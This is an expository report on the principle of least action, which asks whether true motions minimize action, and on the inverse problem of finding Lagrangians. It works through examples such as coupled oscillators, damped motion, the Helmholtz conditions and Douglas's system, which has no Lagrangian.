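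The limit is stricter when paths can leave the plane of the orbit. If we tilt the Earth's orbit slightly around the line through its starting point and the Sun, a planet on the tilted orbit meets the Earth on the far side of the Sun after about six months. A full year of the Earth's motion is therefore not a path of least action.

The same flight can also have the least value of one traditional action but only a stationary value of the other. In uniform gravity, Hamilton's action is always least, because only one true path joins two places in a given time. Maupertuis's principle fixes the energy instead, and Gray (2009) points out in *Principle of least action* that two throws at the same speed but different angles can then pass through the same point.

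For example, a 1 kg ball thrown at 10 m/s lands 8.66 metres away whether it leaves at 30 or 60 degrees, again with g rounded to 10 m/s². Maupertuis's action is about 83.3 for the low throw and 86.6 for the high one. The high throw passes its conjugate point on the way down, 3.3 metres above the ground, so a path close to it with the same energy has less action. The ball still follows the high path if it is thrown at 60 degrees. Hamilton's action is least for both flights.

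### Does thrift survive over short stretches?

A defender of Maupertuis can reply, with good reason, that nature economizes at every step, and that this fully characterizes how bodies move under forces derived from a potential energy. Gray and Taylor show that every sufficiently short piece of a true path has the least action, whatever the potential energy. A disturbance that must start and end at zero can't grow large in a short time, so the kinetic part of the second variation outweighs the potential part. The converse also holds: if every short piece of a curve has the least action, the curve is a true path.

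A true path can be "short" in time without having the least action. However little time we allow, infinitely many true paths of the fourth-power oscillator can join the same two places, because a body with more energy can fit in more swings. Only the path that covers the least distance has the least action. But each of the others is made up of shorter pieces that have the least action between their own endpoints, so this qualifies the defence without refuting it.

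A motion can have the least action over every short stretch without having the least action overall. Similarly, the traveller who passes the South Pole takes the shortest route on every short leg but still goes 2,000 km farther than necessary. A fund like the one Maupertuis imagined would depend on the total action. We can replace the single moments in Euler's argument with short stretches, which do have the least action, but the inference to the whole motion still fails for a weight on a spring once the motion lasts longer than half a swing.

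The short-path result is also less informative about nature than it sounds. It holds for any potential energy, so it would still hold if forces were quite unlike the real ones. It also depends on the sign of the action, which Euler already knew was arbitrary. Feynman's formula for a fast particle makes the action least over short stretches, but Gray writes the formula with the opposite sign, which makes the action greatest. Kassner (2018), in *The principle of stationary action*, likewise treats a relativistic action that is either a maximum or at a saddle point.

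Even with the usual sign, whether the action is least depends on which alternatives we compare. Physicists often write Hamilton's action in terms of position and momentum p, as ∫ (pv − H) dt, where v is the velocity and H is the energy, and vary position and momentum independently. The true motions and their actions stay the same. But changing the momentum by δp while leaving the path alone lowers the action by ∫ (δp)²/2m dt, while some other changes raise it. As Gray and Taylor note, every true motion is then at a saddle point, however short it is. The short-path defence therefore describes true paths correctly, but it doesn't restore the idea that the action is a resource nature tries to save.

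### What is left for Leibniz

Leibniz's version of the principle was weaker. According to Veldman, Leibniz required changes in nature to be the "most determined", meaning that some quantity is either a minimum or a maximum. Taken literally, this version also fails, because the action of the weight on the spring over 1.5 seconds is neither a minimum nor a maximum.

A better reading comes from his account of refraction, in which pairs of routes with equal "ease" merge at the true one. We can find such pairs for the spring by taking one shape of disturbance at a time. A disturbance of size ε and its mirror image of size −ε have the same action, and they merge at the true path when ε is zero. This works whether the disturbance raises or lowers the action, so the reading applies even at a saddle point, but it supports only the claim that the action is stationary.

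However, a stationary action does not always determine a single path. If a weight on a spring starts at the midpoint and must be there again half an oscillation later, swings of every size satisfy these conditions and have the same action. If it must instead be 1 centimetre from the midpoint then, no true path exists. For this oscillator, these problems arise only for exceptional time intervals, but the fourth-power oscillator regularly has many true paths between the same endpoints. Gray notes that, in practice, physicists choose among them by specifying the starting velocity.

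Leibniz's weaker principle therefore still holds when the action is not a minimum, provided that "most determined" means stationary and does not imply a unique path. The principle also never depended on action being a resource that nature uses up. In the reading that Veldman reports, Leibniz cared that some quantity takes an extreme value, not which quantity it is.

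## One motion, many Lagrangians

Leibniz had good reason not to insist on one quantity, because the motion of a body often does not determine a unique one. Different Lagrangians can give exactly the same motions. Some differ only trivially, for example by a constant factor. For others, the choice of Lagrangian affects whether the true path has the least action, how much energy the body has, and which symmetry lies behind a conservation law.

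### Trivial changes

As Euler noted, the scale and sign of the action do not matter. We can therefore multiply a Lagrangian by any nonzero constant without changing the motion, because the action stays stationary along the same paths. A negative constant swaps minima and maxima but leaves saddle points as saddle points.

We can also add the total time derivative of any function F of position and time to the Lagrangian without changing the motion. *Dynamics* (2023) shows that the integral of dF/dt along a path is the value of F at the finish minus its value at the start, so every path with the same endpoint conditions gains the same amount of action. In the Euler–Lagrange equation, the added term dF/dt = ∂F/∂t + v ∂F/∂x contributes d/dt(∂F/∂x) to both sides, and the contributions cancel.

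Even this change can alter a Lagrangian's appearance a good deal. The thrown ball has L = ½v² − 10y. If we choose F = 10ty, then dF/dt = 10y + 10tv, and the sum is

L = ½v² + 10tv.

The new Lagrangian has no potential energy term. Its Euler–Lagrange equation is d/dt(v + 10t) = 0, which still gives dv/dt = −10. Since F is zero at both ends of the flight, every action in the earlier table stays the same, including −33.3 for the true path. Spending time high up lowers a path's action under the first Lagrangian, while rising early, when t is small, and falling late lowers it by the same amount under the second.

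Offen (2024), in *Machine learning of continuous and discrete variational ODEs with convergence guarantee*, must account for both kinds of change because his method infers a Lagrangian from observed motions. He calls Lagrangians equivalent if they differ only in these ways, and this report calls them *trivially equivalent*. He must also prevent the method from returning a Lagrangian that is only a total derivative, because it would give all paths between the same endpoints the same action and so fit any observed motion.

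Two Lagrangians are *alternative Lagrangians* if they give the same set of motions but are not trivially equivalent.

### A body with no forces on it

For a free body moving along a line, take any function F(v) of the velocity alone as the Lagrangian. Position does not appear in it, so the Euler–Lagrange equation is

d/dt(F′(v)) = F″(v) dv/dt = 0.

If the second derivative F″ is never zero, dv/dt must be zero, so the body moves at constant velocity. The usual choice of F is ½v², but v² + v⁴ also works, as does ln v for paths with positive v.

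Feynman's driver had to cover 10 metres in 2 seconds. The table compares a steady drive with two uneven ones. In the first, the car moves at 0.5 m/s for 0.2 seconds and then at 5.5 m/s. In the second, it moves at 14 m/s for 0.2 seconds and then at 4 m/s.

| Drive | ∫ v² dt | ∫ ln v dt |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 50 | 3.22 |
| Slow start | 54.5 | 2.93 |
| Fast start | 68 | 3.02 |

The steady drive has a smaller integral of v² and a larger integral of ln v than any other drive. All the drives have the same average speed, and varying the speed around a fixed average raises the average of a function that curves upwards, such as v², and lowers the average of one that curves downwards, such as ln v.

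Using −ln v instead of ln v would make the steady drive a minimum in both columns, but the two Lagrangians would still rank the other drives differently. Under v², the slow start comes second and the fast start third, and −ln v swaps them. Multiplying a Lagrangian by a positive constant or adding a total derivative keeps all the paths in the same order, and multiplying by a negative constant reverses it. None of these changes can swap second and third place while leaving first place alone, so v² and ln v are alternative Lagrangians.

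### A second Lagrangian for the thrown ball

Alternatives also exist when there are forces. *Not so Classical Mechanics* gives a recipe that turns any quantity that stays constant during the motion into a Lagrangian. For the ball, half the square of the energy gives

L = v⁴/24 + 5yv² − 50y².

Here ∂L/∂v is v³/6 + 10yv and ∂L/∂y is 5v² − 100y. After some rearrangement, the Euler–Lagrange equation becomes

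(½v² + 10y)(dv/dt + 10) = 0.

The first bracket is the ball's ordinary energy, which is 50 joules for a launch at 10 m/s. Since this is not zero, the second bracket must be zero, which is Newton's law again. For the paths y = ct(2 − t), the new action is (4/15)c⁴ + (16/3)c³ − (160/3)c². It is flat at c = 5, the true path, where its value is −500 instead of the original action's −33.3.

But it is also flat at c = 0. A ball that hovers at height zero has no energy, so the first bracket is zero and the equation holds even though nothing supports the ball. *Not so Classical Mechanics* raises the worry that some Lagrangians of this type might introduce spurious motions and so describe a different system. The new Lagrangian is therefore a true alternative only if we leave out motions with zero energy.

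### Two oscillators and three actions

The next example needs no such exclusion. Take two weights of 1 kg on separate springs, each with a frequency of 1 radian per second, at positions x and y. With a dot for each time derivative, their equations of motion are ẍ = −x and ÿ = −y. The same equations describe a single body on a table that springs pull equally strongly towards the centre in both directions. *From the Equations of Motion to the Canonical Commutation Relations* (2010) discusses a family of Lagrangians for such systems, which includes these three:

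- **Sum:** ½(ẋ² + ẏ² − x² − y²)
- **Product:** ẋẏ − xy
- **Difference:** ½(ẋ² − ẏ² − x² + y²)

The sum is the usual kinetic minus potential energy, and its Euler–Lagrange equations are the two equations of motion. The difference gives ẍ = −x and −ÿ = y, and the second is just ÿ = −y with the sign reversed on both sides. For the product, ∂L/∂ẋ is ẏ and ∂L/∂x is −y, so the Euler–Lagrange equation for x is ÿ = −y, and the one for y is ẍ = −x. The equations are swapped between the coordinates, but together they allow exactly the same motions.

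The table shows how much each action changes when we disturb any true motion lasting one second by the half-wave sin(πt) in one coordinate or both.

| Disturbance | Sum | Product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x only | +2.2 | 0 | +2.2 |
| y only | +2.2 | 0 | −2.2 |
| x and y, same direction | +4.4 | +4.4 | 0 |
| x and y, opposite directions | +4.4 | −4.4 | 0 |

The true path has the least action for the sum, but it is a saddle point for the product and the difference. Shortening the time does not change this, because for every disturbance that increases the action, another decreases it by the same amount. The rule that every short piece of a true path has the least action therefore holds for the sum but fails for the other two. Reversing the sign of the Lagrangian, which helped with ln v, does not help here because the path remains a saddle point.

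A physicist might still prefer the sum because it continues to work when the system changes. Suppose a weak spring connects the two weights. We can adjust the sum by adding the new spring's potential energy. The difference can no longer be adjusted, because no Lagrangian with the kinetic part ½(ẋ² − ẏ²) gives the new equations. This follows from a condition in Gitman and Kupriyanov (2018), in *On the action principle for a system of differential equations*, on how the coefficients of the velocities must fit the forces. The same condition does allow an adjusted version of the product, though. If the connecting spring has stiffness k, the Lagrangian

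ẋẏ − (1 + k)xy + ½k(x² + y²)

gives the right equations for both weights. So this test rules out one of the two rivals but not the other.

### Energies, momenta and symmetries

The momentum for each coordinate is the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to that coordinate's velocity. The energy is the sum of each velocity times its momentum, minus the Lagrangian, and it stays constant if the Lagrangian does not depend explicitly on time. Different Lagrangians give different results for the two weights. The last column uses the motion x = 2 cos t, y = cos t.

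| Lagrangian | Momenta for x and y | "Energy" | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | ẋ, ẏ | ½(ẋ² + x²) + ½(ẏ² + y²) | 2.5 |
| Product | ẏ, ẋ | ẋẏ + xy | 2 |
| Difference | ẋ, −ẏ | ½(ẋ² + x²) − ½(ẏ² + y²) | 1.5 |

With the product Lagrangian, the momentum conjugate to x is the velocity of the other weight. With the difference Lagrangian, the total energy is zero when both weights swing equally far and negative when the second swings farther. All three expressions for the energy stay constant in every motion of the weights, and the choice of Lagrangian only determines which one we call the energy.

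For the thrown ball, the alternative Lagrangian gives half the square of the ordinary energy, or 1,250 instead of 50. Even a trivial change to the Lagrangian can change the energy. The ball's Lagrangian without potential energy, ½v² + 10tv, has an energy of ½v², which varies, and a momentum of v + 10t, which stays constant at 10.

The choice of Lagrangian also affects the link between symmetries and conservation laws. Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous transformation that leaves the Lagrangian unchanged, or changes it only by a total time derivative, has a corresponding conserved quantity. For transformations of the coordinates that leave the Lagrangian exactly unchanged, this quantity is the sum of each momentum multiplied by the rate at which the transformation shifts its coordinate.

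The angular momentum of the body on the table, xẏ − yẋ, stays constant, and the usual explanation is that the system looks the same after a rotation. A small rotation shifts x in proportion to −y and y in proportion to x. This leaves the sum Lagrangian unchanged, and with momenta ẋ and ẏ the rule gives −yẋ + xẏ, which is the angular momentum.

The product Lagrangian is unchanged by a squeeze, though not by a rotation. A squeeze multiplies x by some factor and divides y by the same factor, so ẋẏ and xy keep their values. A small squeeze shifts x in proportion to x and y in proportion to −y. With momenta ẏ and ẋ, the rule gives xẏ − yẋ, the angular momentum again. For the difference Lagrangian, *From the Equations of Motion to the Canonical Commutation Relations* obtains it from a third transformation, which mixes x and y the way switching to a moving observer mixes position and time in relativity.

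A squeeze also turns every possible motion of the weights into another possible motion, so it is a symmetry of the equations whichever Lagrangian we choose. But *Symmetries and Reduction. Part II* (2021) shows that Noether's theorem gives no conserved quantity for this symmetry when we use the sum Lagrangian, although it does give one when we use the other Lagrangian.

Trivially equivalent Lagrangians do not differ in this way. *A geometric derivation of Noether's theorem* (2025) adds a total derivative to a Lagrangian with rotational symmetry. The momenta change, but Noether's theorem still gives the same angular momentum because it also accounts for the added term.

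*Noether's first theorem and the energy-momentum tensor ambiguity problem* (2021) examines what could justify choosing among alternative Lagrangians to find the "correct" conserved quantity. It argues that this depends on whether we can appeal to anything beyond the equations of motion. For the body on the table, we could say that rotation is the right symmetry because turning the whole apparatus makes no difference, whereas squeezing it would change the table. This is reasonable, but it relies on facts about the apparatus that the equations for x and y don't contain.

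Choosing one Lagrangian would not settle every such question. Conservation of energy is commonly attributed to the laws of physics not changing with time, but *Do symmetries "explain" conservation laws?* (2020) gives other transformations that lead to the same conserved energy for a free particle. One leaves time unchanged and shifts each point of a path by an amount proportional to the velocity there. With L = ½v², this changes the Lagrangian only by a total derivative, and Noether's theorem again gives ½v².

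### Motion with friction

A body that slows down through friction seems a poor candidate for a least-action principle, because it loses its ordinary energy. Yet the simplest such body has infinitely many Lagrangians. Suppose a boat coasts forwards and loses speed at a rate equal to its speed, so that dv/dt = −v. Kochan, in *Direct Quantization of Equations of Motion*, lists a whole family of Lagrangians for this motion, including

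- ½v²eᵗ,
- −e⁻ᵗ ln v, and
- v ln v − v − x.

The first Lagrangian gives the Euler–Lagrange equation d/dt(veᵗ) = 0, or eᵗ(dv/dt + v) = 0. The second gives e⁻ᵗ(v + dv/dt)/v² = 0. For the third, ∂L/∂v is ln v and ∂L/∂x is −1, so the equation is (dv/dt)/v = −1. All three give dv/dt = −v.

The third Lagrangian does not depend explicitly on time, so its energy stays constant even though the boat is slowing down. The usual formula gives this energy as v ln v − (v ln v − v − x) = x + v, which is not energy in the ordinary sense. Since v shrinks towards zero, x + v is the position where the boat will come to rest. For example, a boat at x = 3 with a speed of 2 has an energy of 5 and drifts towards x = 5.

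A weight on a spring with friction satisfies ẍ + γẋ + ω²x = 0, where γ measures the strength of the friction. Caldirola and Kanai used the ordinary Lagrangian multiplied by a growing factor:

L = e^(γt) (½mẋ² − ½mω²x²).

Because the factor depends on time, it is not one of the trivial changes. When we differentiate the momentum, m e^(γt) ẋ, the product rule produces an extra term, m γ e^(γt) ẋ. The Euler–Lagrange equation is therefore

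m e^(γt) (ẍ + γẋ + ω²x) = 0,

and the extra term has become the friction. The energy that goes with this Lagrangian is the ordinary energy multiplied by e^(γt). For a weight that still swings back and forth, it rises and falls during each swing but returns to the same value after every full one. The growing factor exactly makes up for what friction has removed.

Harry Bateman had found another method in 1931, which Kaewkhao and Phantusen (2026), in *A Time-Dependent Canonical Transformation between Bateman and Doubled Caldirola–Kanai Systems*, set out step by step. He began by multiplying the equation of motion by a new variable, y, and integrating over time:

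∫ m y(ẍ + γẋ + ω²x) dt.

This integral is stationary under every change in y only if the bracket is zero, which is the equation we wanted. The same trick would work for almost any equation. The drawback is that y becomes a second coordinate with its own equation of motion, ÿ − γẏ + ω²y = 0, where the friction term has the opposite sign, so y gains energy while x loses it.

After an integration by parts, a change of sign and the addition of a total derivative, Bateman's Lagrangian takes the form

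L = mẋẏ + ½mγ(xẏ − yẋ) − mω²xy.

Varying y gives the damped equation for x, and varying x gives the growing one for y. Without friction and with m and ω equal to 1, Bateman's Lagrangian is the product Lagrangian for two oscillators. It isn't strictly an alternative to the Lagrangian of Caldirola and Kanai, because it describes two variables instead of one. But according to *Symmetries of the quantum damped harmonic oscillator* (2012), Bateman himself obtained the single-variable version from it by setting y = e^(γt) x. His Lagrangian then becomes twice that of Caldirola and Kanai, plus a total derivative.

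The conserved energy in Bateman's version is mẋẏ + mω²xy. Kaewkhao and Phantusen define two new coordinates, u = (x + y)/√2 and w = (x − y)/√2, and rewrite the conserved energy as the energy of the u motion minus the energy of the w motion. These two energies always change at the same rate, so their difference stays constant. The difference has no lower limit.

Kaewkhao and Phantusen reject the idea that the mirror oscillator receives the energy that the damped one loses, because this would require a relation between the two motions that most solutions do not satisfy. For example, the mirror variable y can stay at zero forever, since y = 0 solves its equation. The damped weight then loses all its energy as usual, but the mirror oscillator gains none, and Bateman's conserved "energy" is zero throughout.

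### Fields with infinitely many Lagrangians

The same freedom exists for some fields, which have a value at every place and time instead of a single position. Their Lagrangians depend on how the field φ changes in time and space, and we integrate over both to get the action. Fairlie (1993), in *Equations with infinitely many Lagrangians*, considers an equation named after Bateman:

φₓ² φₜₜ + φₜ² φₓₓ − 2φₓ φₜ φₓₜ = 0,

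where the subscripts mark derivatives with respect to position x and time t. Any Lagrangian of the form φₜ F(φₜ/φₓ) leads to it, for almost any function F.

A point where the field has a given value moves at velocity −φₜ/φₓ, and the equation requires this velocity to stay constant. Each value of the field therefore travels like a free particle. The arbitrary function in Fairlie's Lagrangian corresponds to the arbitrary F(v) for a free particle.

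Fairlie finds that such equations are not typical, but "not uncommon" either. Few of them, however, have the symmetries of space or of relativity, which allow no preferred direction, so he concludes that most cannot be used in physics.

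## When equations of motion come from a Lagrangian at all

Fairlie's equations have infinitely many Lagrangians, but other equations have none. The *inverse problem* is to decide whether given equations of motion come from a Lagrangian and, if so, how many. It matters to the dispute about purpose because the claim that nature economizes action cannot apply to a motion that has no action. A system with one coordinate always has infinitely many Lagrangians, while a system with two may have none. In that case, a small change to the equations can restore one.

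### Equations as written and equations with a multiplier

Hermann von Helmholtz asked a strict version of the question in 1887. Move everything in the equation of motion to one side, so that it reads E = 0. Is there a Lagrangian for which d/dt(∂L/∂ẋ) − ∂L/∂x is the same expression as E, term by term? For one coordinate, there is one exactly when

∂E/∂ẋ = d/dt(∂E/∂ẍ)

on every path, including paths that do not solve the equation. With several coordinates, further conditions compare the equations in pairs.

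A weight on a spring with friction fails this test. Its equation is ẍ + γẋ + ω²x = 0, so the left side of the test is γ, while the right side is the derivative of 1, which is zero. If we multiply the equation by e^(γt), both sides of the test become γe^(γt), and the equation passes. The new equation describes the same motions because e^(γt) is never zero.

The looser version of the problem allows this kind of multiplication. With several coordinates, the multiplier is an invertible matrix g, so each new equation can mix the old ones. Its entries may depend on time, position and velocity. If the equations of motion are ẍⱼ = fⱼ(t, x, ẋ), we look for a multiplier matrix and a Lagrangian with

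Σⱼ gᵢⱼ(ẍⱼ − fⱼ) = d/dt(∂L/∂ẋᵢ) − ∂L/∂xᵢ.

Do and Prince (2014) write in *New progress in the inverse problem in the calculus of variations* that this version is usually named after Hirsch, and that few people know Sonin solved the one-coordinate case in 1886, a year before Helmholtz's paper. The product Lagrangian for two weights on springs, where varying one weight's coordinate gives the other's equation of motion, is an example with two coordinates. Its multiplier matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0).

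The strict version depends heavily on how an equation is written. In *The Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations for Discrete Systems*, Barbero-Liñán, Farré Puiggalí and colleagues (2017) rewrite ẍ = x as e^(ẍ−x) − 1 = 0. Both forms have the same solutions, which come from the Lagrangian ½(ẋ² + x²), but the strict test rejects the exponential form. The question of what a moving body might be aiming at is about its motion, so the looser version is the relevant one.

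### The Helmholtz conditions

To test for a multiplier matrix, we first calculate two matrices from the equations of motion. The matrix A has entries Aᵢⱼ = −½ ∂fᵢ/∂ẋⱼ and records how the forces depend on velocity. The other is

Φ = −∂f/∂x − A² − dA/dt,

where ∂f/∂x has entries ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ and d/dt is the rate of change along a true motion. When the forces do not depend on velocity, A is zero and Φ is just −∂f/∂x. Two neighbouring motions a small distance ξ apart then satisfy ξ̈ = −Φξ, so Φ governs how fast they separate or come together.

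A Lagrangian exists exactly when some invertible matrix g satisfies the four Helmholtz conditions:

1. gᵢⱼ = gⱼᵢ
2. dg/dt = gA + Aᵀg
3. gΦ is symmetric
4. ∂gᵢⱼ/∂ẋₖ = ∂gᵢₖ/∂ẋⱼ

Here Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. The multiplier g must be invertible, since multiplying by zero would turn any equations into 0 = 0.

Conditions 1 and 4 hold because gᵢⱼ must equal ∂²L/∂ẋᵢ∂ẋⱼ. Accelerations enter the Euler–Lagrange equations only through the time derivative of ∂L/∂ẋᵢ, in which that second derivative multiplies ẍⱼ. Partial derivatives of L can be taken in any order, which gives condition 1 for second derivatives and condition 4 for third derivatives.

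Condition 2 fixes how g changes as the system moves, so once we know g at the start of a motion, we know it throughout.

For forces that do not depend on velocity, Φᵢⱼ measures how much a change in coordinate j affects the acceleration of coordinate i. Condition 3 says that after g has reweighted and mixed the equations, the influence of j on i must equal the influence of i on j. This is a little like Newton's third law, except that g can restore a balance the original equations seem to lack.

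With one coordinate, only condition 2 is nontrivial, so one unknown function must satisfy one equation. With two coordinates, g has three independent entries, and conditions 2 to 4 amount to six equations. With three coordinates, there are six entries and 17 equations. Solutions therefore become harder to find as the number of coordinates grows.

### Springs with friction and springs in pairs

For the damped weight, f is −γẋ − ω²x and A is γ/2. Condition 2 becomes dg/dt = γg, and g = e^(γt) solves it.

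We can rebuild the Lagrangian by integrating this multiplier twice with respect to velocity, since g is the second derivative of L with respect to ẋ. This gives ½e^(γt)ẋ² plus a term proportional to ẋ and a term without ẋ. We can set the term proportional to ẋ to zero, because for a single coordinate it equals a total time derivative plus a term without ẋ. The remaining term must supply the spring term e^(γt)ω²x in the equation of motion, so it is −½e^(γt)ω²x². This is the Lagrangian of Caldirola and Kanai for a mass of 1 kg.

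There are infinitely many others, because if c is any quantity that stays constant during the motion, c e^(γt) also satisfies condition 2. The three Lagrangians for the coasting boat arose this way. Their multipliers are eᵗ, e⁻ᵗ/v² and 1/v, and since veᵗ is constant for the boat, each is eᵗ times a constant of the motion. More generally, Gitman and Kupriyanov point out that we can choose the multiplier freely at t = 0 for every position and velocity, and the equation then determines it at all later times. A system with one coordinate therefore has as many different Lagrangians as there are functions of two variables.

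Now take two weights on separate springs without friction, with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂. The forces do not depend on velocity, so A is zero and each entry of g must stay constant during a motion. The matrix Φ has ω₁² and ω₂² on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Condition 3 then reduces to

g₁₂(ω₁² − ω₂²) = 0.

If the frequencies are equal, this condition holds automatically, and any constant invertible symmetric matrix will work, including those for the sum, product and difference Lagrangians. If the frequencies differ even slightly, g₁₂ must be zero, which rules out the product Lagrangian but still allows the sum and difference.

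### A pair of equations with no Lagrangian

The American mathematician Jesse Douglas showed in 1941 that the equations

ẍ + ẏ = 0 and ÿ + y = 0

have no Lagrangian of this kind. There is nothing exotic about the motions. The coordinate y swings like a weight on a spring, while x drifts at a steady rate and swings too. One solution is y = cos t, x = 3t − sin t.

Gitman and Kupriyanov's proof takes only a few lines. The only velocity-dependent force is −ẏ in the equation for x, so the only nonzero entry of A is A₁₂ = ½. The matrix Φ has 0 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Condition 3 requires g₁₂ = 0, as it did for the two springs of unequal frequency. The off-diagonal part of condition 2 is

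dg₁₂/dt = ½g₁₁.

Since g₁₂ is always zero, its rate of change is zero, so g₁₁ must be zero too. The first row of g now contains only zeros, so the matrix is not invertible, and multiplying by it would eliminate the equation for x.

In these equations, y affects x but x does not affect y. Small changes to them show that this one-sided influence is not the whole explanation.

| Equations | A Lagrangian |
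|---|---|
| ẍ = −ẏ, ÿ = −y | none |
| ẍ = −y, ÿ = −y | ½(ẋ − ẏ)² + ½ẏ² − ½y² |
| ẍ = −ẏ, ÿ = −y + εẋ | ½εẋ² + ½ẏ² − ½y² + εẋy |

In the second row, y still pushes x without any reaction, but the push depends on y's position instead of its velocity, and a Lagrangian exists. In the third row, x pushes back with strength ε, and a Lagrangian exists for any nonzero ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the motions approach those of Douglas's system, but x disappears from the Lagrangian.

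So equations of motion can gain or lose a Lagrangian through changes too small to measure. This is awkward for the view that an action reveals nature's purpose, since the purpose would have to appear and disappear with the same changes.

### When only unfamiliar Lagrangians remain

Friction can also rule out the usual Lagrangian while leaving others. Gitman and Kupriyanov consider a charged particle that moves in a plane across a uniform magnetic field and loses energy by radiating. With α for the friction and β for the strength of the field, its equations are

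ẍ = −αẋ − βẏ and ÿ = βẋ − αẏ.

Without friction, the particle moves in a circle, and the usual Lagrangian is the kinetic energy plus a magnetic term. Both diagonal entries of its multiplier matrix are 1. With friction, condition 3 reduces to αβ(g₁₁ + g₂₂) = 0, so the diagonal entries must sum to zero. Even the weakest friction therefore excludes the usual Lagrangian, and no Lagrangian for the damped particle turns into the usual one as the friction goes to zero.

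A Lagrangian that does work is

L = ½ẋ ln(ẋ² + ẏ²) + ẏ arctan(ẋ/ẏ) − αx − βy.

According to its two Euler–Lagrange equations, the logarithm of the speed falls at the constant rate α, and the direction of motion turns at the constant rate β. These equations are equivalent to the original ones unless the particle is at rest.

The kinetic part of the second variation determines whether a short piece of path has the least action, and g now takes the place of the mass in that part. If the diagonal entries of g add up to zero, some disturbances raise the action and others lower it, so the true path is a saddle point, however short it is. This is true for every Lagrangian the damped particle has, so the claim that nature economizes at every step fails for all of them.

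### How many Lagrangians there can be

Douglas worked out every case for two coordinates in 1941. Hojman, Gamboa and Méndez (2012), in *Dynamics determines Geometry*, list the three possible outcomes: no Lagrangian, exactly one apart from trivial changes, or infinitely many.

The middle outcome is the one that a believer in purpose would hope for. A three-coordinate example in Do and Prince contains such a pair of equations:

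ẍ = ty and ÿ = x.

No force depends on velocity, so every entry of g stays constant during a motion. Condition 3 requires g₂₂ = t g₁₁. Two constants cannot keep a changing ratio t unless both are zero, so only g₁₂ is left. Condition 4 then prevents g₁₂ from depending on velocity, and condition 2 makes it a plain number. Apart from trivial changes, the only Lagrangian is

L = ẋẏ + ½x² + ½ty².

This motion has a single action, but the action's kinetic part is ẋẏ, as in the product Lagrangian for two weights. The true path is therefore again a saddle point over every time interval.

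With three or more coordinates, mathematicians have solved only some classes of equations. The classes depend on the eigenvalues of Φ, which are the factors by which Φ stretches certain directions. Do and Prince summarize the main results for n coordinates:

- If Φ stretches every direction equally, as for weights with the same frequency, the choice of g involves n arbitrary functions of n + 1 variables.
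- If the eigenvalues all differ and each direction has two constants of motion of its own, as when every weight has its own frequency, the choice involves n arbitrary functions of two variables.

Do and Prince added the class in which the eigenvalues differ and exactly one direction lacks its own pair of constants. Such a system either has no Lagrangian or has a family of them that depends on n − 1 functions of two variables. Their method starts with every candidate that has the right general form and discards, step by step, those that cannot satisfy the remaining conditions. They proved that if q directions lack their own constants and no consistent set of candidates has emerged after q steps, there is no Lagrangian.

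Gitman and Kupriyanov write that equations of motion in two or more coordinates generally have no Lagrangian, while Do and Prince find it remarkable how many of their classes of equations contain some that do. These statements are compatible because equations chosen at random will usually have no Lagrangian, as there are more conditions to satisfy than unknowns, but equations with some structure often have one. The forces that physicists study most have a potential energy, which guarantees a Lagrangian.

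There is less agreement on how close the general problem is to a solution. Biesecker (2009) wrote in *The Inverse Problem of the Calculus of Variations for Systems of Second-Order...* that a complete solution for ordinary second-order systems "remains elusive", because no general formula gives the answer directly from the equations. Prince, Mestdag and Martín de Diego (2026), in *Variational Inverse Problems for Second Order ODEs with and without Constraints*, described the same problem as well understood and credited Thoan Do's 2016 thesis with the most comprehensive outline of a solution. An outline of the classes with a procedure for each is progress, but it is not the kind of formula Biesecker had in mind.

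Biesecker also shows that many equations do not have infinite families of Lagrangians. He reports Fels's proof that a single fourth-order equation has at most one multiplier, up to a constant factor. Biesecker solved the problem for a class of field equations, which always have finitely many independent multipliers. For two fields u and v that depend on x and y, the pair uₓᵧ = v, vₓᵧ = u has two independent Lagrangians. Changing the second equation to vₓᵧ = xu leaves only one, and changing it to vₓᵧ = uₓ leaves none.

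### Two multipliers give constants of motion

If a system has two multiplier matrices, comparing them can reveal quantities that the motion conserves. With one coordinate, condition 2 makes both multipliers change at the same proportional rate, so their ratio is constant. The thrown ball's usual Lagrangian has the multiplier 1, and the alternative built from the square of the ball's energy has the multiplier ½v² + 10y, so the ratio is the energy.

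Hojman and Harleston extended the idea to several coordinates in 1981. Let g and h be two multiplier matrices for the same equations, and let R = g⁻¹h. If we differentiate R and use condition 2 for both matrices, most of the terms cancel and leave

dR/dt = RA − AR.

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and RA and AR have the same trace. So the trace of R does not change during the motion, and the same argument works for every higher power of R.

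The charged particle without friction (α = 0) is an example, because both its usual Lagrangian and the logarithmic one apply. The trace of R is zero, which gives no information. The trace of R² is 2/(ẋ² + ẏ²), so the speed must be constant, as it is for a particle moving in a circle.

The method does not always produce anything new. For two weights with equal frequencies, the sum and product Lagrangians have constant matrices, so the traces are the same for every motion. When the method does work, each extra Lagrangian may encode a fact about the motion that the first did not make obvious. Barbero-Liñán and colleagues show that the same thing happens when time advances in separate steps.

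### Motion under constraints

A rolling disk cannot slip sideways, but it can reach any position on the floor by rolling and turning. This constraint is *nonholonomic*, meaning that it restricts velocities in a way that does not reduce to a restriction on positions. The floor exerts a reaction force just strong enough to maintain the constraint, and the resulting motion does not in general make an action stationary in the usual way. Physicists instead use the Lagrange–d'Alembert principle, which adds this force to the Euler–Lagrange equations. We can still ask which Lagrangians, combined with such a force, give the observed motion.

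Prince and colleagues show that this question has even more ambiguous answers than the original one. Take a free particle of mass 1 with the constraint ż = −xẏ. The reaction force must point along (0, x, 1), and the motion is

ẍ = 0 and ÿ = −xẋẏ/(1 + x²).

Adding the term (xy + z)ẋ to the Lagrangian would, without the constraint, produce a real force, similar to a magnetic one, with components (−xẏ − ż, xẋ, ẋ). With the constraint, the first component vanishes and the other two form a vector parallel to the reaction force, which adjusts to cancel it.

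Suppose the particle is at x = 1 with ẋ = 1, ẏ = 2 and therefore ż = −2. Without the extra term, the reaction force is (0, −1, −1). The extra term adds a force of (0, 1, 1) and changes the reaction to (0, −2, −2), so the total force stays the same. As Prince and colleagues note, observing constrained motion may therefore not be enough to identify an unknown external force.

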